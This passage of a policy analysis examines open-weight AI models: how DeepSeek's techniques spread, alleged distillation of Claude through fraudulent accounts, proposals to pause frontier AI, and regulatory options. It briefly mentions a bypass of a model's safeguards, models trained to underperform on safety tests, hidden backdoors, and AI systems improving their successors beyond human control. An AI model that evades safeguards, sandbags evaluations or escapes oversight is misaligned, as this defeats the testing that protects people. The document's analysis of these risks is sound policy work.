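An older DeepSeek design spread in a similar way. A model stores data about the tokens it has already read, which takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's "latent attention" compresses this data, as the survey *DeepSeek* (2025) explains. Moonshot used the design in Kimi K2, and *Vortex* (2026), a paper on running such models faster, notes that Z.ai uses it in its GLM models.

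DeepSeek could have spread these methods through papers alone. Published weights also prove that a method works in a full-sized model and provide the exact settings, but they aren't always the starting point. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* traces part of K3's design to academic work. Open research probably mattered more than open weights in the spread of Gated DeltaNet, another way to reduce the computation attention requires. It appeared in late 2024 and built on an earlier design called Mamba. By mid-2026, related methods were in Ai2's Olmo Hybrid, Alibaba's Qwen and Kimi K3. Moonshot says that its version, together with other changes to the design and training, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

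### The spread of reasoning training

DeepSeek also published the training method behind R1, known as GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Earlier methods usually needed a second large model to estimate an answer's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. Mistral adapted GRPO for its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June 2025, and Ai2 did so for Olmo 3.

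OpenAI's closed o1 was the first model on the market trained to reason at length, four months before DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1, and that OpenAI and Google, which have the most computing power, also developed modern language models and the laws describing how they improve with scale. R1 gave other developers a working method for something they were already trying to build. So far, open releases have lowered the cost of training and running models more than they have changed developers' goals.

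It is also unclear how much closed developers have borrowed. The essay *America First* says that several Chinese techniques have become central to American models, but gives no examples. Closed developers rarely publish their designs, so outsiders can't check.

#### Could a shared design hold open models back?

Ding suspects that sparse attention is one reason why open-weight models still trail closed ones. The argument is based on a mathematical task in which a model must combine information from all over a text to work out where to look, and then read what is there. Debugging a large program is similar, since the programmer has to follow calls through many files to find out which function to examine. Ding proves that a model with sparse attention and too few layers does barely better than guessing, while a model with full attention can solve the task with only two layers.

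Current models have enough layers to escape this limit. Ding also shows that sparse attention can solve the task perfectly whenever

k^(L−1) > N

where k is the number of tokens selected, L the number of layers and N the length of the table the model has to look things up in. With DeepSeek's 2,048 tokens and only three layers, the left side is 2,048², or about 4.2 million, more than the million tokens that Mistral Large 4 can process at once. Large models have dozens of layers. They might still fail to learn the solution in training, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

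The timing also does little to support Ding's argument. Moonshot switched to sparse attention with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was closer to the best closed models at its release than K3 had been at its own. Ding accepts that differences in computing power and training data also contribute, and these seem the more likely explanation.

### Learning from closed models

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. One way for companies with smaller computing budgets to compensate is to distil a stronger model, which means training their own model on its outputs.

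On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers, collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts. According to Anthropic, they collected answers on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers, which produces the scores that training methods such as GRPO need. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

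| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at MiniMax's estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about 26 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 100 billion |

Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot apply the same rate and are only rough. For comparison, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model. If the estimates are roughly right, MiniMax and Moonshot had plenty of material, while DeepSeek had too little for broad copying, although data on a few well-chosen tasks could still have been useful.

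The accusation comes from Anthropic, a competitor that wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses and other technical records, but outsiders can't inspect those records. Even if every detail is correct, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the companies' models.

#### How much distillation helps

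DeepSeek's own distilled models give some idea of the benefit and its limits. The scores, in per cent, are from tests of competition mathematics (AIME), other mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
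| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost more than half on the other two tests. A developer that looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate what distillation can transfer. From several kinds of evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but doesn't remove it. If distillation cut the necessary computing to a quarter, for example, the disadvantage would still be 2.5-fold. Developers also need their own trial-and-error training, because a model can't learn everything by copying finished answers.

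The dispute sharpened when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, as The Decoder reported. In the view of Interconnects, distillation contributed relatively little to K3 at most. Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, said in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (2026) that such worries are largely overblown because distillation takes up only a short part of training.

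The dates are consistent with a limited role for Fable in K3's training. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot began offering K3 37 days later, on 16 July. Moonshot had enough time to collect Fable's answers and use them in the last stage of training, but K3's long first stage must have started well before Fable was available. Moonshot could have used older Claude models earlier. There are also other explanations for K3's quality. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to question their compute advantage* quotes Dylan Patel, head of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, who credits a small, very talented team with strong research. Patel adds that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

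Distillation also works whether or not the follower releases its own model. Moonshot could have learned from Claude, kept K3 closed, and caught up just as quickly. Publishing the weights affects the developers who come later.

### Open models as starting points for others

In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a programming model. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that its Kimi K2.5 model provided "the foundation" for Composer 2. Cursor had trained K2.5 on more text and then by trial and error. MarketWatch reported that another American company, Thinking Machines, used outputs from K2.5 to fine-tune its first Inkling model.

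These two cases are better evidence than the accusations against Chinese companies, because the source of the model isn't in dispute. Cursor's case also depends directly on open weights, because a company can buy answers from a closed model but can't continue training it unless the developer allows it. Without K2.5 or a similar model, Cursor would have had to pay for the whole first stage of training or build on a weaker model.

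Abilities may also pass through several companies' models. If Moonshot used Claude's answers to train K2.5, then Composer 2 and Inkling could have gained some of Claude's abilities through that Chinese model, without their developers asking Anthropic. Nobody has measured how much ability is passed on this way.

It is harder to tell whether all this has made open models catch up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models matched the first leading closed model in about half the time of the previous era. The result depends on which closed model counts as first. Catching up took 8.5 months in the second era. In the third, an open model passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months but took 6 months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes it as surprising that closed developers'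 lead didn't grow, given how much more computing they have. Distillation and shared methods probably explain part of this, but so do talent and rented chips.

### How closed developers responded

Developers' own statements are the clearest evidence that open rivals influenced them. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the competition on X and said the company would "pull up some releases". Four days later he credited R1 for OpenAI's decision to show users more of its models' reasoning, which the company did in early February. Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason for abandoning its commitment to closed models, according to Epoch AI.

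R1 was probably also one reason OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, though the company was already losing developers to Llama and Qwen, and American politicians wanted an alternative to Chinese models.

#### Faster releases

Closed developers release models more often than they used to. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average time between leading closed releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. They also estimate that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after finishing its training, while Anthropic released Fable about 114 days after finishing Mythos.

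In June 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball described how competition could cause this haste. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that developers have only a few months after a release to charge high prices before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them money. Open models shorten that period, because many companies can sell the same model as soon as its weights are released.

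But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly compete with each other. Cloutier and colleagues describe the 51-day average as the pace of that duopoly, and AI systems that write code have also sped up development. Altman's promise is better evidence than the averages, but it is still limited, because OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January 2025, about when the company had said in December that it would.

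#### Secrecy and restricted access

Closed developers were secretive before they had strong open rivals. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training details in March 2023, citing competition and safety, when the best open model was the newly leaked LLaMA. It hid o1's reasoning from users in September 2024, before DeepSeek had published a reasoning model. The release of DeepSeek's R1 then led OpenAI to show users more of its models' reasoning.

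Distillation has had a more visible effect on access. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said it had tightened identity checks for the types of accounts distillers most often abused, including those for education, security research and start-ups, and was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. These measures may also hinder honest researchers. But Anthropic objects that rivals copy its models and that some of them work under an authoritarian government, so it would have the same reason for these measures if the rivals kept their weights private.

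Anthropic also limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls Anthropic's warning in the announcement that similar abilities would soon "proliferate". Anthropic therefore expected others to catch up and wanted to give defenders time to prepare. A closed competitor with weak safeguards would have been a similar worry, but open weights make the defenders' deadline firmer because nobody can withdraw them.

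Some closed developers have also publicly defended open weights. After Moonshot announced K3, OpenAI and Google signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never asked for a ban and repeated the call for stricter limits on chips that he had made after R1.

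### How long could a leader pause?

Willison reported that on 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published K3's weights, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing progress without stopping it, and thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

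A developer that slows down alone risks losing its lead. Lags are usually measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that what matters for a pause is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If the leader stopped and open models kept improving at the pace the best closed models had set, they would need almost 7 months to close the 8-point gap that Epoch AI measured in early 2026.

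This is less than Amodei's extra year. But followers might slow down too, because they would have no better model to learn from. At half the pace, they would need almost 14 months. *America First* argues that the US could therefore slow the whole world's progress by slowing its own developers, but says that this is speculation. Nobody knows how much of a model like K3 depends on American models, though the evidence on distillation suggests that some of it does, but not nearly all.

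#### The measures companies have proposed

So far, companies have proposed much shorter delays. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) sees Amodei as more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman as more concerned with how advanced it becomes.

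Open models that trail the leaders have little effect on a 14-day wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this rule, if Anthropic kept to it, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei also suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay full automation by about two months. Both delays are shorter than the leaders' current lead over open models, although the forecasts are very uncertain.

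Lifland, who works for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that a slowdown that long probably needs an international agreement.

#### Are open weights the immediate problem?

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 24 November, argues that open weights are a distraction from the main danger. danielms is most worried about AI systems that improve their own successors until people can no longer control them. According to the post, current open models aren't capable enough to start this process and the companies that publish them lack the computing power for it, whereas closed developers have the computing power and much stronger internal models. danielms concludes that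 governments should stop frontier development, and thinks they can do this without banning open weights. danielms discloses working for a company that sells access to open models.

This argument is persuasive for the next few months. Epoch AI's comparison of computing budgets supports it, and unreleased models probably give closed developers a longer lead than public tests show. The argument is weaker for a long pause. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped for two years, Moonshot or DeepSeek could reach today's frontier in that time, unless the rules also applied to them or they couldn't get enough chips. Another LessWrong post, *AI researchers and executives continue to underestimate the…*, argues that the defences Anthropic's chief executive proposes are largely unworkable in open models, and that even very careful closed developers therefore can't prevent a loss of control worldwide.

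Amodei, by contrast, wrote in his July post for Anthropic that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not past it, and that open weights matter far less than chips. He worries most about an authoritarian state having the strongest model, which he thinks it might train in secret. On this view, a pause fails when a rival catches up, whether or not the rival publishes anything.

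Open weights still make a long pause harder to enforce. Someone breaking an agreement could start from K3's published weights and skip a training run that probably took more than 10²⁵ operations. They would still need a lot of computing power to go beyond the frontier, so danielms and Amodei both have reason to prioritize computing power.

#### Do open models slow the frontier themselves?

Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". If customers can get a similar model for much less, closed developers earn less, raise less from investors, and build the next generation more slowly. Interconnects largely agrees and welcomes the slowdown, since it would give society more time to adapt.

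Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that Ball's position is inconsistent. If the best models are much better than open ones, customers will keep paying for them, and if they aren't, there is less reason to protect the investment in them. This objection is slightly oversimplified, because a model can be worth more than its rivals and still earn too little to fund a very expensive successor.

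There is no clear sign yet that open releases have slowed investment in frontier AI. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic's annual revenue grew by more than $65 billion between May 2025 and August 2026, even though open models improved a great deal over the same period. Anthropic might have grown even faster without them, but if open models have held back frontier investment, the effect has been too small to see in its sales.

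## What could governments do about open weights, and would it work?

A government can restrict what developers publish and what hosts sell in its own territory, but it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, and it can't recall the copies afterwards. The US government considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in July 2026 but did not go ahead. The most promising measures are those that still work after a foreign release, such as checks by large hosts and better screening of DNA orders. Stopping dangerous weights before publication would require rules in both the US and China.

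### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived ideas that US officials had already dropped. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the administration had considered four measures against Chinese models:

- putting their developers on the Entity List, which names organisations that companies may not supply with controlled American technology without a licence;
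- a security warning to discourage American companies from using the models;
- new supply-chain rules;
- an order letting American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped all four, but some of these officials had since left.

On 22 July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The same day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to block Chinese models, arguing that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few American suppliers. The administration still defended open weights in general. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), it distinguished ordinary distillation from large-scale copying through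 fraudulent accounts.

Two days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared an industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. They admitted that developers lose control of weights after release, but they asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards, and Lawfare, a site on law and national security, later put the total at over 230. Amazon was absent at first but appears in a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which does not list Anthropic, Apple or Oracle.

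Dario Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would not stop them. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But he doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

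Nvidia and Anthropic both opposed a blanket ban, but their other proposals suit their businesses. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs large models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing and sell access to closed models. Meta sells advertising, and OpenAI mainly sells access to closed models.

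The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. That report and Amodei's denial could both be true if Anthropic asked only for narrower measures. The administration backed off after the industry protested, and turned to making American models more competitive. In July, additions to the Entity List had seemed certain to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that none had followed by mid-October.

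### Who would have to act, and when

| Option | Who must act | When | Could the US apply it to Chinese models alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on downloads or use | American users and hosts | After publication | Yes, but criminals would ignore it |
| Export control on weights | The developer's own government | Before publication | No |
| Export control on chips | Chip sellers and data centres | Before training | Yes |
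| Testing above a threshold | Developers and testers | Before publication | Only if the developer cooperates |
| Staged release | Developers | Before publication | Only if the developer cooperates |
| Duties on hosts | Cloud companies and model websites | After publication | Yes, at American hosts |
| Liability | Legislators and courts | After harm | Rarely |
| Safe harbour | Legislators and developers | Before publication | Hardly |
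| Public funding | Governments | Before training | No, but American models could attract their users |
| Stronger defences | Software makers, DNA suppliers, health agencies | At any time | Yes |

### Bans on downloads or use

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List might not stop Americans from downloading its models. As ComplexDiscovery explains, a listing mainly restricts what companies send to the listed firm, while sanctions can restrict American transactions with it. A full ban would also have to cover private copies and American hosts.

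Such a ban could keep careful companies from using models with hidden faults or political bias. It would do little against criminals, who could get a copy from another holder or use a renamed version. Just Security, a national security law journal, calls a rushed ban "bound to fail" because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Legitimate users would pay more. In June 2026, Willison found that most hosts charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5.

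Governments can more easily ban models from their own purchases, since they can make suppliers disclose what their software runs on. Zhou describes two American proposals of this kind. One would keep Chinese models and software built on them out of federal agencies. The other would keep Chinese models and models substantially derived from them out of the Defense Department. The second would probably cover Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. It would be harder to apply to a model trained partly on Kimi's answers, because inspectors can't easily tell from a model's weights whose outputs the developer used.

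### Export controls on weights and chips

A developer that posts weights for everyone can't know who will receive them, so requiring an export licence for each recipient would amount to banning publication. Just Security argues that such controls would make developers check their customers, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about misuse at home. The controls also wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. If the US restricted only its own developers, Just Security expects users would move to Chinese models.

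Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. Chips are one such point, because a developer needs many of them to produce a model it can publish. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department required overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil would also need additional licences.

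These rules could slow the training of K3's successors but can't affect K3 itself. Companies may get around them through smuggling, front companies or more efficient training. Honest data-centre operators in the five countries will also have to deal with the extra licensing.

### Testing and staged release

Testing can keep dangerous weights private only if it happens before publication. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting models onto the American market only if they pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Refusing market access is a serious penalty for the developer of a closed model, but a developer that gives its weights away would lose less, mainly business customers and sales through American hosts.

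An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of access to test a model before release, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the resulting framework is explicitly not meant to restrict open models after release. It quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

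The American and British institutes that tested K3 before its release had no power to stop Moonshot from releasing it. A mandatory test would give them that power over developers within their governments' reach. Developers might respond by training models to do badly on the tests, or by keeping them just below the threshold for testing. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, so the largest developers would bear the delay and expense.

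Governments could also require developers to wait before publishing weights and to give selected defenders access first. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also objects to treating release as a simple choice between open and closed. If China had required 60 days between K3's launch on 16 July and the publication of its weights, people could have downloaded K3 on 14 September, seven weeks later than they did. Alibaba published a comparable model in August, so the rule would have had to cover Alibaba as well. Someone with early access could also leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA, and defenders without early access would have to wait along with the attackers.

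### Hosts and liability

Governments would do better to regulate hosts than downloaders because most users of large models rent access. Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, argues that firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act. Governments could require large hosts to identify customers, keep security logs and investigate suspicious use. No provider stopped Epoch AI's work on Firefox, so providers' checks could be improved.

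A state hacking group could avoid these checks by buying its own servers, and others could use a foreign host or a smaller model. Legitimate customers would lose some privacy, and small hosts would struggle most with the cost. The White House once considered a much stricter rule that would have made hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models. A cautious host would probably stop offering those models because it couldn't rule out a backdoor.

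Liability would make developers or hosts pay for some of the damage their models help cause. This works best when the company can pay. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in damage, the expected damage is $5 million. But a start-up with $10 million in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is $100,000. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap but might make publishing too expensive for small developers. Victims would also have to show which model an attacker used, and investigators can rarely establish that. Collecting damages from a developer in Beijing would also be difficult.

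### A safe harbour and public funding

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it meets specified conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes one for open weights. A law could, for instance, protect developers who allow outside tests, run a worst-case fine-tuning test and publish the results. That would reward work many developers now skip. But the safe harbour would give developers little reason to test unless they would otherwise face substantial liability. If the conditions were too easy, developers could gain protection with superficial tests, and victims might have nobody to sue.

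Public money could instead pay for better open models. Hedlin argues that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will leave the field to China. This would help companies that want a safer model, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from choosing GLM-5.3. It would also be expensive. The $152 million that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 is about half of what Z.ai spent on research and development in the first six months of 2026.

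### Stronger defences

Better defences protect against misuse of open and closed models from any country, and against attackers who use no AI. Özcan and colleagues include societal preparedness among the measures that could make open models safer. This could mean screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks earlier and paying volunteers to repair widely used software.

Attackers can still look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen or a hospital machine that nobody has updated. The measures cost public money and cause some delay for laboratories, but they don't take models away from anyone. They are also slow to build, so governments would need to start before an open model makes a new kind of attack possible. The months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent may not be enough time to set up a screening system.

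### The June 2026 order and GLM-5.2

The US government tried controlling a closed model in June 2026, hours before Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both |
| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The department exempts selected partners from the restriction on Mythos 5 |
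| 30 June | Anthropic announces the end of the controls and says Fable 5 will return the next day |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm in Washington, when it was already the morning of 13 June in Beijing. Z.ai can't have developed GLM-5.2 in response to the order, which was only hours old when the model was released. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* does link the two events, noting that restrictions on American AI make open models more attractive.

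Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users at short notice, so Americans lost access too. The company believed the government was reacting to a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which it said had exposed only minor, already known flaws.

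The order also stretched export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that remote use of software wasn't an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The German broadcaster DW reports that the department lifted the controls after less than three weeks, and that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

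GLM-5.2 couldn't replace Fable 5 or Mythos 5, particularly in hacking, so the order did deny foreign users capabilities they couldn't get by downloading a model. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November, matched the newer Fable 5.1 on Raschka's measure of general ability. Even if the order had stayed in force, it would have protected Fable 5's lead in general ability for less than five months. The lead in building exploits would probably have lasted longer, since GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos 5 by a wide margin on ExploitBench.

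A government that controls access to a closed model can therefore delay foreign access until an open model catches up. The delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing software, but the June order initially cut them off as well. An American testing law or waiting period would not have bound Z.ai either. Legal duties on companies that host models could have covered American companies among the nine providers that Willison found selling GLM-5.2 on 17 June, but not someone running the model privately.

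### Free-speech objections in the United States

An American law against publishing weights could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that block speech before it happens. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

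It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they mainly serve as instructions for machines. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to the strongest protection. Rozenshtein's view seems more convincing for the weights themselves, since people don't read them to learn what their developer thinks. But a court might care more about what people can write with them.

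Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system while the question remains open. One model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and prove their case there. A regulator that followed this procedure couldn't leave a developer's application unanswered.

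American users could also challenge a download ban under the First Amendment if weights count as speech. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China, but Americans have some right to receive speech from abroad. Chip controls, public funding and DNA screening largely avoid these objections because they don't forbid anyone to publish.

### What would need Chinese agreement

Mandatory tests, waiting periods and limits on publication would need Chinese participation to cover the strongest open-weight models, because Chinese companies publish most of them. Amodei concedes that effective testing would have to be global, with the Chinese Communist Party "on board". The US and China wouldn't necessarily need a treaty, because each could apply similar limits to its own developers. China's draft export rules would give its officials a way to track releases, but they would also make open publication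 relatively easy.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

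These agreements are a long way from a common standard for publishing weights. The US tightened its chip controls three days before the November meeting. It can impose those controls without China's consent, but they may make it harder to get China's consent for anything else.

Biological weapons are probably the easiest place to start. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible there because China also has an interest in preventing such attacks. Cooperation on hacking is less promising, since both governments use hacking for espionage and would value a model that finds software flaws. A biological agreement could also be fairly narrow. Developers would test models for a few dangerous abilities before publication and withhold the weights of any that failed, while most models remained free to download. Each side would still need a way to check the other's tests, perhaps by letting foreign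 inspectors question a model on the developer's servers before the weights are released.
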